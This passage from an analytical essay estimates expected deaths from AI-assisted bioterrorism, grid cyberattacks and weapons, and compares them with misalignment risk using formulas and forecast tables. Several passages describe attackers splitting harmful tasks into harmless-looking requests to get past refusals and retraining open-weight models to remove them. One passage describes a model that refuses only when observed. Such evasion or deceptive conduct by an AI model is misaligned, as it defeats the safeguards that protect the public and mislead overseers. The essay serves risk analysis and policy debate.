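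The probability is just as hard to estimate. A months-long outage would probably require lasting damage to many parts of a grid. States are the attackers most capable of this, but they already employ experts, so they have less to gain from AI than a small group would. They also have reasons to hold back, including the risk of retaliation. Hutchins told Wilson that he suspects leading states are stockpiling their most advanced tools for future use, so the absence of such attacks so far does not show that nobody could carry one out.

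AI could still increase the risk by making attacks quicker to prepare. Attacks on industrial equipment have historically required specialized knowledge and months of expensive planning. The United States and Israel spent years preparing Stuxnet, their attack on Iran's nuclear program, and built a replica of the equipment to test it on. If AI allowed a much smaller organization to prepare a similar attack, people with fewer reasons for restraint could attempt one.

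In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) argue that analysts often underestimate such disasters because they infer future risks only from past experience. They propose that one group write detailed scenarios while insurance specialists independently estimate the probability and cost of each. This would make an estimate's assumptions easier to examine and could expose implausible steps in a scenario, but it could not supply the missing evidence about how people would die in a months-long outage.

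For now, a near-termist could reasonably include a small probability of a very long outage, but should state the assumed probability and death toll separately. For example, an added annual risk of 0.01 percentage points and a toll of one million deaths give an expected 100 deaths a year, while 0.1 percentage points and five million deaths give 5,000. Both pairs of assumptions are guesses, and choosing between them changes the estimate by more than all the measured deaths from ransomware and short blackouts.

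### Chemical and conventional weapons

AI might also help people use chemicals, explosives, guns or drones. The evidence for this is weaker than for epidemics or cyberattacks. The five cases Anthropic disclosed in September 2026 concerned biological research, so they provide no basis for estimating deaths from other weapons.

Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, propose estimating the harm from catastrophic terrorism by multiplying the rate of attempts, the share that succeed and the harm each success causes. They think AI help with planning will probably raise the number of attempts and the success rate. They are less confident that it will make each attack more severe, because attackers still have to carry out the plan in the physical world.

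These judgments are not estimates of deaths. Kempkey and colleagues express confidence in the direction of each change, not its size, so a rise in success rate from 10% to 11% would support the same judgment as a rise from 10% to 50%. They also assume that attackers can access sufficiently capable AI.

AI's contribution to the harm from weapons such as drones is hard to isolate. Kempkey and colleagues report that drone attacks by Mexican cartels rose from five in 2020 to 233 in 2022, with another 260 in the first half of 2023. They attribute the spread of such methods so far to human skill rather than AI. Counting all the recent growth in drone attacks as added risk from AI would therefore greatly overstate that risk.

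Chemical agents do not spread from person to person, so the attacker must deliver enough of the substance to reach each victim. Aum Shinrikyo's 1995 sarin attack on the Tokyo subway killed a little over a dozen people. Killing 12,000 would take nearly a thousand such attacks.

Conventional weapons already kill far more people, so even a small percentage increase could matter. Suppose terrorists kill 8,000 people a year worldwide, nearly all with guns and explosives. If AI made their attacks 10% deadlier overall, it would add 800 deaths a year. That increase would be easy to miss because deaths from terrorism vary from year to year for many other reasons.

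Wars in which governments use AI to kill people could add more deaths than terrorism. Kempkey and colleagues cite a count of 61 armed conflicts involving states in 2024, the most since the data begin in 1946, but do not estimate AI's effect on direct deaths in these wars. To include those deaths, a near-termist would need to know how many more people armies kill with AI than they would have killed with other weapons. AI could increase the total by making attacks cheaper, or reduce it where more accurate weapons replace indiscriminate bombardment.

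## Working out how much sooner the harm falls

Someone deciding whether to prioritize AI misuse may want to know its effective timeline, meaning how soon the harms the argument relies on are likely to occur. Whether this timeline is short depends on whether we count catastrophes or deaths, though it seems short because the AI systems involved already exist or will exist within a few years.

### The chance of at least one epidemic

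If the risk is the same every year, the chance of at least one catastrophe within n years is

1 − (1 − h)^n

where h is the yearly risk and n is the number of years. The chance that one year passes without a catastrophe is 1 − h. Multiplying n of these together gives the chance that all n years pass without one, and subtracting the result from 1 gives the chance of at least one catastrophe.

In Righetti's model, AI that crosses two thresholds of practical help raises the yearly risk of an epidemic started by a lone attacker from 0.15% to 1.05%. The added risk is 0.9 percentage points, so h = 0.009. The chance of at least one epidemic that would not have happened without AI is about 9% over ten years (1 − 0.991^10) and about 17% over twenty.

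The formula can also be solved for the time it takes the chance of an epidemic to reach a given level. The table shows these times for the total risk, including the baseline. The middle column uses a more cautious uplift, in which AI makes biologists twice as likely to succeed in the laboratory and everyone else five times as likely.

| Chance of at least one epidemic | Without AI (0.15% a year) | Cautious uplift (0.42% a year) | Both thresholds crossed (1.05% a year) |
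|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7 years | 2 years | 1 year |
| 10% | 70 years | 25 years | 10 years |
| 50% | 462 years | 165 years | 66 years |

AI that crosses both thresholds makes every wait about seven times shorter, but the number of years saved varies from six to nearly 400. Insurers often use the return time, which *Pandemic risk*, a study of expected losses from influenza, defines as one divided by the yearly risk. By that measure, the wait falls from 667 years to 95.

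Waits for an attack get shorter as more people become able to carry one out. *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) gives an example with 3,000 molecular biologists, each able to end civilization. Adding one more shortens civilization's median lifespan by 28 days. That implies a median of about 230 years, which would halve if the number of biologists doubled. In Righetti's model, AI multiplies the number of capable people by eleven but cuts the waits only to a seventh, because most of the people it adds are less inclined to attack than the biologists.

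The formula assumes that we know h, but we don't. The 90% range for the yearly risk with AI runs from 0.15% to 12.75%, so the chance of at least one epidemic in twenty years could be anywhere from 3% to 93%. Using an average value of h can also mislead. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the added risk is 0.1% a year and a 10% chance that it is 8.1%. The average is still 0.9%, but the chance of at least one epidemic in twenty years is about 10%, not 17%. It is lower because much of the average comes from the high-risk case, where epidemics may happen repeatedly, and the formula counts only whether there is at least one.

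### Expected deaths among people alive now

Over n years, the expected number of added deaths among people alive today is

D = N × (m₁s₁ + m₂s₂ + … + mₙsₙ)

- D is the number of people alive now whom AI-assisted attacks are expected to kill.
- N is the number of people alive now, about 8.2 billion.
- m is the added chance that a person who is still alive in a given year dies in such an attack that year. The small number beside it indicates the year.
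- s is the share of today's population that has not died of something else by that year.

Righetti's medians imply 12,000 added deaths a year, so m is about 1.5 in a million. If nobody died of anything else, these deaths would total 240,000 over twenty years, and an average person alive today would have about a 1 in 34,000 chance of being among them.

Allowing for other causes of death changes this only slightly. Shulman and Thornley calculate in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that 6.45% of Americans alive today will die of other causes within ten years. If the same rate applied worldwide and continued for a second decade, the total would fall to about 225,000, or 1 in 36,000.

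Over longer periods, s limits the total even if the attacks never stop. Adding up s for every future year gives the average number of years that people alive today have left. *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction*, an online essay, roughly estimates this at 32.5 years by subtracting a mean age of 38 from a life expectancy of 70.5. The estimate is somewhat low, since people who have reached 38 can expect to live beyond 70.5. At 12,000 deaths a year, 32.5 years gives a total of 390,000.

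The essay concludes that counting only people alive now implies a fairly short time horizon. If everyone died ten years from now instead of today, about 6% fewer of the people alive now would be killed, which is a modest difference. The date matters more if we count years of life, because people still alive in ten years would already have lived ten of their remaining years. By that measure, the loss would be about 30% smaller.

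### Sooner harm and larger harm

The size of a catastrophe can matter far more than its date. An epidemic in Righetti's model kills 2.5 million people on average, while extinction would kill about 3,300 times as many. A 0.9% yearly chance of such an epidemic therefore has the same expected deaths as about a 1 in 360,000 yearly chance of extinction.

For comparison, Shulman and Thornley estimate that an average American alive today has about a 1% chance of dying in a global catastrophe within ten years. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people. Using Toby Ord's estimates for AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war, they put the chance of one at 17% over the next hundred years. If the risk is constant, that is 1.85% per decade. They multiply this by 5/9, because at least five billion of at most nine billion people would die, and allow for other causes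 of death.

| | Epidemic due to AI help for lone attackers | Global catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Chance over ten years | 8.6% | 1.85% |
| Average person's chance of dying in it over ten years | 1 in 68,000 | 1 in 100 |

The epidemic is nearly five times as likely to happen as extinction, but the average person is almost 700 times less likely to die in it. Counting AI misuse brings forward the expected date of the first catastrophe, but it also makes the typical catastrophe far smaller than extinction. Someone who accepts the misuse argument because "AI could cause a catastrophe within ten years" may be combining the probability of the epidemic with the death toll of extinction.

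Surveys about "catastrophic" outcomes can encourage this mistake. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts gave 18 of 24 AI risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes by late 2030. They placed weapons and cyberattacks among the risks with the highest expected severity. A 10% chance over five years is 2.1% a year, more than twice the added risk in Righetti's model. But we cannot convert it into expected deaths without knowing how many deaths the experts had in mind.

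The date of the first catastrophe is also less uncertain than the death toll. When Righetti's reviewers gave ranges for the baseline without AI, the high and low ends differed by a factor of about 100 for the risk of an epidemic and about 1,000 for deaths. The range for deaths is wider because it combines uncertainty about whether an epidemic happens with uncertainty about how bad it would be.

### Three meanings of an effective timeline

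**The date of the first catastrophe.** This meaning most favors the misuse argument. If AI crosses both thresholds now, the chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker reaches 10% around 2036 instead of around 2096. Nearly all these epidemics would be catastrophes, meaning they would kill at least 100,000 people. Even so, the chance does not reach 50% until the early 2090s, when most of today's adults will be dead. The yearly risk would have to be 3.4% for the chance to reach 50% within twenty years.

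The result also depends on which catastrophes we count. If we count pandemics of any cause, AI misuse barely changes the timeline. The Center for Global Development puts the chance of another pandemic on the scale of COVID-19 within 25 years at 50%, which implies about 2.7% a year. If 5% of AI-assisted epidemics were that large, they would add 0.045 percentage points to the yearly risk, and the cumulative chance of such a pandemic would reach 50% about five months sooner.

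The **average date of expected deaths** is the average of the years in which people might die, weighted by the expected deaths in each. If the yearly toll is constant over twenty years, the average date is about ten years away. The date would be the same whether 12 people or 12 million died each year, so a close date does not mean that the harm is large.

Adding misuse to a larger and later danger barely changes the average date of the expected deaths. Suppose someone believes there is a 1% chance of extinction thirty years from now. Ignoring other causes of death, that is 82 million expected deaths, on average thirty years away. Misuse that kills 12,000 people a year until then adds only 360,000 deaths, on average fifteen years away. Including them makes the average date 24 days earlier. By this measure, misuse does shorten the effective timeline, but by so little that it is almost irrelevant.

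**The date by which prevention must begin** can be much earlier than either of the other dates, because defenses take time to build. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner argues for making the most of "adaptation buffers" instead of relying on efforts to stop dangerous capabilities from spreading. The Cognitive Revolution's podcast episode *Helen Toner* describes these buffers as the time between when an AI capability is first demonstrated and when it becomes widely accessible. Society can use that time to become more resilient.

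The latest date to start building a defense is the date when access becomes wide minus the time the defense takes to build. If a company demonstrates a model in 2027 that can coach novices through laboratory work, and an open-weight model matches it in 2029, then work on a defense that takes five years to build should have started by 2024. The right time to start can therefore have already passed even if the first attack is probably decades away.

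A defense that misses that date can still save lives. Suppose the added risk is already 0.9 percentage points, and a defense that takes five years to build would then halve it. Starting now would prevent 6,000 expected deaths a year for fifteen years, or about 90,000 over the next twenty years. Each year of delay would mean another 6,000 expected deaths. The value of starting promptly is proportional to the deaths it prevents, so an early deadline alone cannot make the defense a priority over other ways of saving lives.

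### Testing the upper ends of the ranges

All these results would be different if the true death toll were near the top of the estimates. With AI that crosses both thresholds, Righetti's upper figure is 305,000 deaths a year, or 985,000 if attackers also get help finding more dangerous viruses. These figures include deaths that would occur without AI, but the median estimate of those deaths is only 2,000.

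*The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy, 2023) gives another set of high estimates. Clancy used answers from the 2022 forecasting tournament to estimate how much the yearly risk of dying in a genetically engineered pandemic would rise once small groups could design much deadlier viruses, perhaps around 2038. The superforecasters' answers imply a rise of 0.0021 percentage points, and the biosecurity experts' answers imply a rise of 0.0385. Both figures cover all engineered pandemics, not only those that AI makes possible.

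The table converts each estimate into a twenty-year total, ignoring deaths from other causes. The first row is an average over several possible levels of uplift, with most of the weight on modest ones.

| Estimate | Deaths a year | Deaths over twenty years | Average person's chance of dying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture of uplift levels | 4,000 | 80,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Righetti, medians | 12,000 | 240,000 | 1 in 34,000 |
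| Means estimated from Righetti's ranges | 50,000 | 1 million | 1 in 8,200 |
| Clancy, superforecasters | 172,000 | 3.4 million | 1 in 2,400 |
| Righetti, top of the range | 305,000 | 6.1 million | 1 in 1,300 |
| Righetti, top of the range with virus discovery | 985,000 | 20 million | 1 in 420 |
| Clancy, experts | 3.2 million | 63 million | 1 in 130 |

For comparison, Shulman and Thornley's figures imply that an American has about a 1 in 500 chance of dying in a car accident over twenty years. Righetti's medians put the risk from lone attackers with AI at about one-seventieth of that, but the top of his range with virus discovery is slightly above the car-accident risk. In the example with a 1% chance of extinction, 305,000 deaths a year would bring the average date of death forward by about eighteen months instead of 24 days, and 985,000 a year would bring it forward by four years.

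Except for the figure based on Clancy's experts, even these tolls are smaller than the expected toll of natural disease. *Estimated Future Mortality from Pathogens of Epidemic and Pandemic Potential*, a modeling study, estimates that respiratory pandemics will kill an average of 2.5 million people a year.

### How a far worse pandemic could dominate the sum

Most years have far fewer than 2.5 million pandemic deaths, and rare disasters account for much of the average. *Can a pandemic cause human extinction?*, an analysis of past epidemics, attributes 94% of expected epidemic deaths, measured as a share of world population, to epidemics that kill at least 0.1% of humanity (about eight million people today) in a year.

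The lognormal curve for deaths per epidemic has an average of 2.7 million. Righetti showed his reviewers that ruling out epidemics with more than 10 million deaths lowers the average to 1.7 million. On the original curve, the deadliest 5% of epidemics account for about 40% of the expected deaths.

Rare but even worse epidemics could account for most of the expected deaths. Suppose one in a thousand AI-assisted epidemics killed half of humanity, while the others killed 2.5 million people on average. The rare case would contribute 4.1 million expected deaths per epidemic, compared with about 2.5 million from all the others. To match the others, the worst case would need a probability of 1 in 3,300 if it killed everyone, or about 1 in 330 if it killed a tenth of humanity.

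Clancy's figures show how much depends on such judgments. Clancy leans towards the superforecasters, whose answers imply a yearly risk of extinction from an engineered pathogen of 0.0002%, or 1 in 500,000. That still comes to about 16,000 expected deaths a year, more than the 12,000 in Righetti's central estimate. The experts' answers imply a yearly risk of 0.0228%, and extinction accounts for about three fifths of the deaths they expect.

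Natural epidemics have killed tens of millions of people, which is good reason to include events on that scale. Any particular probability for an attack that kills billions is much harder to justify. Such an attack would require a virus unlike any that has caused a known pandemic, and a lone attacker is among the people least able to make one. A near-termist should therefore calculate the total with and without such an attack. If the conclusion changes, the argument depends on a guess about the worst case, even if the evidence about ordinary attackers is sound.

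Waiting would not settle the matter either. In the example where one epidemic in a thousand kills half of humanity, the chance of such an epidemic within twenty years is about 1 in 5,600, so twenty years without one would be almost equally likely whether the estimate was correct or ten times too high.

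## Testing the case if transformative AI is late or misalignment risk is low

The misuse argument is supposed to work even if transformative AI is decades away, or if people manage to keep it under control. To test this, we can vary when transformative AI arrives and how likely it is to be catastrophically misaligned. Combining an early or late arrival with a high or low risk gives four possible worlds. Righetti's medians imply that lone attackers with AI would kill 12,000 more people a year, and for simplicity we can assume that rate in all four worlds. The worlds then differ in how long these deaths continue and in how many people misalignment would kill.

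### Forecasts of transformative AI

Even two founders of Google DeepMind disagree about how soon such AI will come. In November 2026, Shane Legg put the chance of "minimal AGI" before 2028 above 50%, with a provisional estimate of 65%, according to *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (Digg, 2026). Legg uses the term for AI that can do the kinds of mental work people can typically do. *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that Hassabis expects AGI within two to three years.

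Ege Erdil, a researcher there, is more doubtful. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) interviewed Erdil and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. They discussed a feedback loop in which AI systems improve AI research so quickly that ten years of progress might take six months, without more computer chips. Erdil gave this a 10–20% chance of happening within three years, while Kokotajlo put it above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. Kokotajlo thinks that unless companies slow down substantially, misaligned AI systems will probably be in control within a couple of years.

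These forecasts concern different events, so they conflict less than they seem to. Minimal AGI could arrive in 2027 and full automation in 2040, and then Legg and Erdil would both be right. Full automation would certainly count as transformative, but minimal AGI might not if companies were slow to use it.

Even 2040 is early for a near-termist, because about nine in ten people alive now would still be living then if people everywhere died at the American rate that Shulman and Thornley use. But Lambert (*When will average people feel AI's impact?*, 2026) thinks AI still hardly touches most people's daily lives and that the revolution it has begun could take a century.

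Recent forecasting errors are a reason for caution about predictions that transformative AI will arrive late. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of actual progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and AI experts also underestimated it. Only the leaders of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, and only slightly. But forecasters who underestimate AI's capabilities could still be right that it will take a long time to change the economy.

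### What misuse adds in each world

In the table, "early" means that transformative AI arrives in ten years, when about 7.7 billion of the people alive today will still be living, and "late" means that it arrives in thirty years, when about 6.6 billion will. High misalignment risk is 7.9%, the figure from Carlsmith used in the 2022 calculation, and low risk is 0.1%, chosen for illustration. A misalignment catastrophe is assumed to kill everyone, and misuse is assumed to kill 12,000 people a year until transformative AI arrives.

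| World | Expected deaths from misalignment | Expected deaths from misuse | Misuse as a share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early, high risk | 610 million | 120,000 | 0.02% |
| Late, high risk | 520 million | 360,000 | 0.07% |
| Early, low risk | 7.7 million | 120,000 | 1.5% |
| Late, low risk | 6.6 million | 360,000 | 5% |

**Early arrival, high risk.** Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center, fears a more extreme version of this world. In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he gives a one in three chance that AI powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year if nobody slows down. He thinks no single current method is more likely than not to let people control it. *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes his view as a 50% chance of disaster if companies move as fast as they can.

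Even a 5% chance of everyone dying would mean 410 million expected deaths, so misuse would add almost nothing. Early arrival also leaves less time for misuse beforehand. If transformative AI came in three years, attackers would have killed 36,000 additional people by then. Some precautions would help with both dangers. Christiano wants companies to pause work on better algorithms until they can protect their models from theft, which would also make it harder for attackers to obtain them.

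**Early arrival, low risk.** In this case, transformative AI arrives soon and does what people ask of it. Misuse could then become far worse, because attackers would have much more capable help, or far less of a problem, because defenders would have it too. Neither possibility supports the misuse argument, which concerns only the weaker systems that come earlier. It is reasonable to fear what a terrorist could do with an obedient superintelligence, but that danger depends on transformative AI arriving.

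**Late arrival, high risk.** If transformative AI arrives in thirty years instead of ten, deaths from misuse triple, but deaths from misalignment fall by only 14%, since most people alive today would still be living. After a delay of a century, a misalignment catastrophe would kill almost nobody alive now, and misuse would make up nearly the whole near-termist case. That case would be much smaller, at about 540,000 deaths if people alive today have 45 years left on average. (The earlier total of 390,000 assumed 32.5 years, which is too low.) A delay might also reduce the risk of misalignment by giving researchers more time to learn how to control advanced AI.

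Misuse matters most in the world where transformative AI arrives late and misalignment risk is low, but even there, a 0.1% risk of misalignment causes 18 times as many expected deaths as misuse. If a misalignment catastrophe killed one person in ten rather than everyone, misuse would account for about a third of the expected deaths in this world, but still less than 1% in the two worlds with high misalignment risk.

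### Whether a longer wait means more deaths from misuse

The table uses the same yearly death toll however long transformative AI takes, but the toll could depend on why it is late. If AI research stalls, AI may never give attackers the help assumed in Righetti's scenario. The best estimate from the 2025 laboratory trial implied 1,200 added deaths a year. Over thirty years, that would mean 36,000 deaths, fewer than the 120,000 from ten years at 12,000 a year.

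If AI keeps improving but companies are slow to adopt it, the late arrival of transformative AI gives much less protection from misuse. A hospital may need years to approve an AI system and retrain its staff, but an attacker can start using a new model the day it comes out.

Risk can also spread after the best models stop improving. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) distinguishes between AI giving existing abilities to more people (diffusion) and AI extending what the most skilled people can do (amplification). A stall in research would limit amplification, but diffusion would continue as open-weight models caught up with the best ones and became cheaper to run, and nobody could recall the copies people had already downloaded.

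Wider access to capable models does not give people a motive to misuse them, though, so the toll may rise much more slowly than access. In Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, the researcher David Manheim says the first question to ask about terrorism is why there is so little of it.

Defenses may also improve. The experts Righetti interviewed compared them to slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes that the others partly cover. The effects of modest improvements can therefore multiply. If better screening of DNA orders, better police work and faster outbreak response each cut deaths by a fifth, total deaths would fall by almost half (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.51).

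The next table compares three paths that all start at 12,000 deaths a year.

| Path | Deaths over 10 years | Deaths over 20 years | Deaths over 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 120,000 | 240,000 | 360,000 |
| Halving every five years | 70,000 | 87,000 | 90,000 |
| Growing 10% a year | 190,000 | 690,000 | 2 million |

Whether a longer wait for transformative AI matters depends almost entirely on how annual deaths from misuse change over time. Extending the wait from ten years to thirty multiplies total deaths by ten on the path where annual deaths grow, but adds only about 30% on the path where they halve every five years. On the declining path, three quarters of the deaths come in the first decade, so the total is similar whether transformative AI arrives in 2040 or 2056.

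The growing path is hard to believe for a full thirty years. It reaches 190,000 deaths in the final year. If this growth came entirely from more frequent attacks, AI would by then be causing an epidemic about every seven years, and governments would probably have responded long before. Deadlier viruses could produce the same growth with fewer attacks, which would give governments less warning. About two thirds of the deaths on this path fall in the last decade, when some of the victims would be people not yet born today. Counting only people alive today lowers the total from 2 million to about 1.7 million.

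The halving path isn't guaranteed either, because defenses would have to spend decades improving faster than AI spreads useful abilities to attackers. A constant toll is a reasonable middle assumption, but mainly because we don't know which effect will be stronger.

### How an obedient AI can serve an attacker

As Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue, making AI better aligned can also make it more useful to an attacker. Suppose an attack takes twenty steps and an AI agent has a 90% chance of carrying out each one as instructed. If the steps are independent, the agent completes the whole plan 12% of the time. If its chance of success at each step rises to 99%, it completes the plan 82% of the time.

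Developers train models to refuse harmful requests. Computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that such training will always be fragile because a model often lacks the context to determine how its output will be used. In their example of phishing, a criminal who wants to steal someone's password with a deceptive message might ask one model to summarize public profiles and another to write a friendly email. Neither request is malicious in itself, and the plan for combining them exists only in the criminal's own software.

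This objection is strongest for tasks with many innocent uses. A request for a persuasive email reveals less about its purpose than a request for help growing a dangerous virus. But legitimate researchers also grow dangerous viruses, and an attacker can divide a project into ordinary-looking questions. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that refusals can hinder casual attackers, which is useful if most people who consider an attack give up easily.

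Refusal training can also help against misalignment, but only if it changes what the model is willing to do. If a model will not work on a pathogen for anyone, including another AI system or a copy of itself, it is harder for attackers to use and less dangerous if its own aims go wrong. But a model that has only learned that refusing earns approval during testing may behave differently when it appears to be unobserved. The training could then still hinder some attackers, but it would give no protection against the model itself.

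Keeping dangerous knowledge out of a model can also help with both misuse and misalignment, because a model cannot use knowledge it lacks, whether for its own goals or someone else's. But a determined attacker with an open-weight model can train it further to restore some of that knowledge or remove its refusals, even if the original model was perfectly aligned with its developer's wishes.

### How low misalignment risk would have to be

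We can calculate the misalignment risk at which the two dangers cause equal expected deaths. Suppose misuse kills 240,000 people over the next twenty years, and any misalignment catastrophe comes about ten years after that and kills everyone. Roughly 6.6 billion of the people alive now would still be living. The break-even risk is

240,000 ÷ 6.6 billion ≈ 0.004%

or about 1 in 28,000. If misuse continued for the full thirty years, the figure would be 0.005%.

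This is the total chance of the catastrophe, including the chance that transformative AI arrives in time. Someone who thinks transformative AI has only a 10% chance of arriving in time can accept a risk ten times as high, about 0.04%, once it has arrived.

The next table repeats the calculation for other estimates of deaths from misuse.

| Estimate of misuse | Deaths over twenty years | Break-even misalignment risk |
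|---|---|---|
| Mixture of uplift levels | 80,000 | 0.001% |
| Righetti, medians | 240,000 | 0.004% |
| Means estimated from Righetti's ranges | 1 million | 0.015% |
| Righetti, top of the range | 6.1 million | 0.09% |
| Righetti, top of the range with virus discovery | 20 million | 0.3% |
| Clancy, experts | 63 million | 1% |

The 2022 calculation gave a 3.7% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2052, higher than every figure in the last column. The comparison makes misuse look relatively large, because the bottom rows compare high estimates of misuse with a middling estimate of misalignment.

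Even someone who firmly doubts that AI could escape human control may still put the risk of catastrophic misalignment above the break-even point. Suppose a sceptic is 99.9% sure that such a catastrophe is impossible, but would accept Carlsmith's 7.9% estimate if it were possible. Their overall risk estimate is 0.1% of 7.9%, or about 0.008%, twice the central break-even figure. They would have to be more than 99.95% sure to expect more deaths from misuse than from misalignment.

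Some people will reasonably distrust a calculation in which such a small doubt outweighs 240,000 deaths. They might ignore any probability below, say, 1 in 10,000. But they would then also have to ignore equally unlikely attacks that kill billions, and some of the highest estimates of deaths from misuse depend on those attacks. The calculation also compares only how many people each danger might kill, and deaths from misuse could be much easier to prevent than deaths from misalignment.

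### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor reject such calculations. They argue that probabilities of AI catastrophe have no sound basis because forecasters have no set of similar past events to count and no precise model to reason from. Forecasters therefore rely on personal judgments, which often differ by orders of magnitude. Narayanan and Kapoor also object that the consequences of restricting AI are just as uncertain, so governments can't decide what to do by multiplying probabilities by outcomes.

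Their alternative is to treat AI as a normal technology, by which they mean a tool that people can keep under control and whose largest effects will take decades. They also call electricity and the internet normal, so the term does not imply that AI will have little effect. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, add that normal does not mean mundane or predictable.

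They expect slow change because a new ability affects the economy only after developers turn it into a product, people learn to use the product, and organizations rearrange their work around it. Factories gained little from electricity for nearly forty years after the first central power station opened, until owners redesigned them around production lines. AI seemed to be following the same pattern in August 2024, when 40% of American adults used generative AI but it assisted with at most 3.5% of working hours.

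That figure predates the current models, but Narayanan still defends the overall view. In a July talk, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) said that the framework holds unless progress breaks sharply from the past, for example because AI starts improving itself. Erdil's estimate implies a 10–20% chance of something like that within three years. So even if the normal-technology view best describes the most likely future, a near-termist may still face a considerable chance of a very different one.

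Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that the true risk might be zero and that research could find out. They compare it to an asteroid that astronomers in early 2025 gave a 2% chance of hitting Earth in 2032. It was always going to either hit or miss, and astronomers learned which by taking more measurements. But a speculative risk can deserve attention even before anyone knows whether it is real. If there is a 1% chance that the danger is real, and a 1% chance of catastrophe if it is, the overall risk is 0.01%, more than twice the break-even figure. Narayanan and Kapoor would fairly reply that both percentages are made up. But without any numbers, nobody could show that misuse deserves priority over malaria either.

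They take misuse more seriously. In a 2026 follow-up, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, they explain that slow adoption doesn't protect against attackers, who can use AI without first having to reorganize an institution. They also think open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones, so restricting access can delay attackers only briefly. They expect transformation to come late and consider misalignment speculative, but they see misuse as a present problem. This is close to the situation in which someone would want a separate argument from misuse.

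Narayanan and Kapoor propose resilience, meaning the ability to withstand and recover from harm whatever its source. Early internet worms caused billions of dollars in damage, and for a time teenagers could shut down major websites. Companies and governments responded with better browsers, automatic testing, faster repairs and rewards for people who reported flaws, without restricting access to computers. For biology, they recommend screening synthetic DNA orders, tracking dangerous materials and paying trusted experts to look for gaps in these controls.

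The comparison with computers may be too optimistic. A company can send a fix to millions of machines overnight, but a new vaccine takes months to develop and test, and people have to agree to take it. They also admit that resilience needs many agencies to cooperate and that governments have so far invested little in it. Their approach could put the world on the path where deaths halve every five years, but only if governments do much more than they do now.

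They also argue that bioterrorism is no more an AI risk than an internet risk, because the same defenses work whether or not the attacker used AI. This is a good reason to fund those defenses, but if AI lets attackers cause deaths they could not have caused without it, it still adds to the risk.

### Whether AI makes biological risk worse first

Other people expect AI to do more harm before defenses catch up. *AI will make biological extinction risks worse before it makes them better* (2026), an online essay, responds to the claim that humanity should hurry to build superintelligence because it could protect us from engineered plagues. It argues that AI will speed up biology as a whole long before it can provide such protection. Even if every model refused to help with weapons, scientists would publish discoveries that made it possible to create a deadlier pathogen. If AI compressed a century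 of progress into a decade, someone might be able to make an extinction-level pathogen by 2036, and governments would have had far less time to prepare.

The essay also suggests that slower progress would prolong the period when biological risk is highest, after AI can accelerate research but before it can stop every attack. Slower progress would also leave more time to solve misalignment. People who think an AI takeover is unlikely often expect slow progress, so they should expect the dangerous period to be long. This is a reason to think misuse deaths could increase if transformative AI arrives late and misalignment risk is low.

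The essay's most dramatic example is AI that achieves a century of biological progress in ten years, but such AI would probably already be transformative, so the example doesn't support the argument about misuse before transformative AI. That argument depends on the milder claim that weaker AI will speed up dangerous research somewhat more than it speeds up protection.

The essay doesn't compare attack with defense. It argues that nobody can make an extinction-level pathogen today, so any new ability to make one raises the risk above zero. That risk would rise, but expected deaths depend on how much it rises and on what happens to smaller epidemics. If AI created a small chance of an extinction-level pandemic but made ordinary outbreaks half as deadly, people alive today might be safer overall.

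Several readers raised related objections in the comments. One pointed out that AI could speed up the management of dangerous research as well as the research itself, and that companies can use a short head start to fix software flaws before attackers exploit them. Another agreed that defenders probably have the advantage in cybersecurity but was not sure the same was true in biology. That commenter thought the United States had become less prepared for a pandemic since COVID-19, because public trust in health authorities has fallen and so have the authorities' budgets. A third suggested deliberately directing AI towards monitoring and other defensive work, which could gain a lot of time even if it did not remove the danger.

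The essay therefore gives a plausible reason to expect a temporary increase, but doesn't estimate its size. A near-termist could model the increase by assuming that annual deaths grow by 10% a year for ten years and then halve every five years. The total over thirty years would be about 390,000 deaths, close to the 360,000 expected if annual deaths stayed constant.

### Biology's share of AI risk

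People who study AI risk disagree about how much of it is biological, with answers ranging from almost none to nearly all. Those who say nearly all argue that an engineered disease is the only method likely to kill everyone in the next few decades, because nuclear weapons need people to launch them and machines that could build other weapons atom by atom may be a century away. But this reasoning also covers a misaligned AI system that releases a disease for its own purposes, which would not be misuse.

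Others claim that biology cannot make up even half of the risk of an AI catastrophe. For now, few groups are skilled enough to use AI to make a much better biological weapon, and it is doubtful that these groups could find a disease ten times worse than any natural one. The same AI also helps researchers develop vaccines and treatments. Once AI becomes far more capable than people, a hostile system would have so many ways to gain power that blocking one of them would hardly reduce the risk.

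A more formal argument compares AI with biotechnology:

1. Nearly all the risk of a biological existential catastrophe comes from deliberate attacks.
2. A deliberate existential catastrophe is at least as likely to involve AI as to involve biology.
3. More than 90% of existential risk from AI comes from accidents, which here include misalignment.

If all three premises are true, the existential risk from AI is at least about ten times that from biology. But the premises are open to doubt. An attacker could use AI to make a biological weapon, so the two kinds of deliberate catastrophe in the second premise overlap. The third premise assumes that misalignment is much more dangerous than misuse, which someone who thinks misalignment risk is low would deny.

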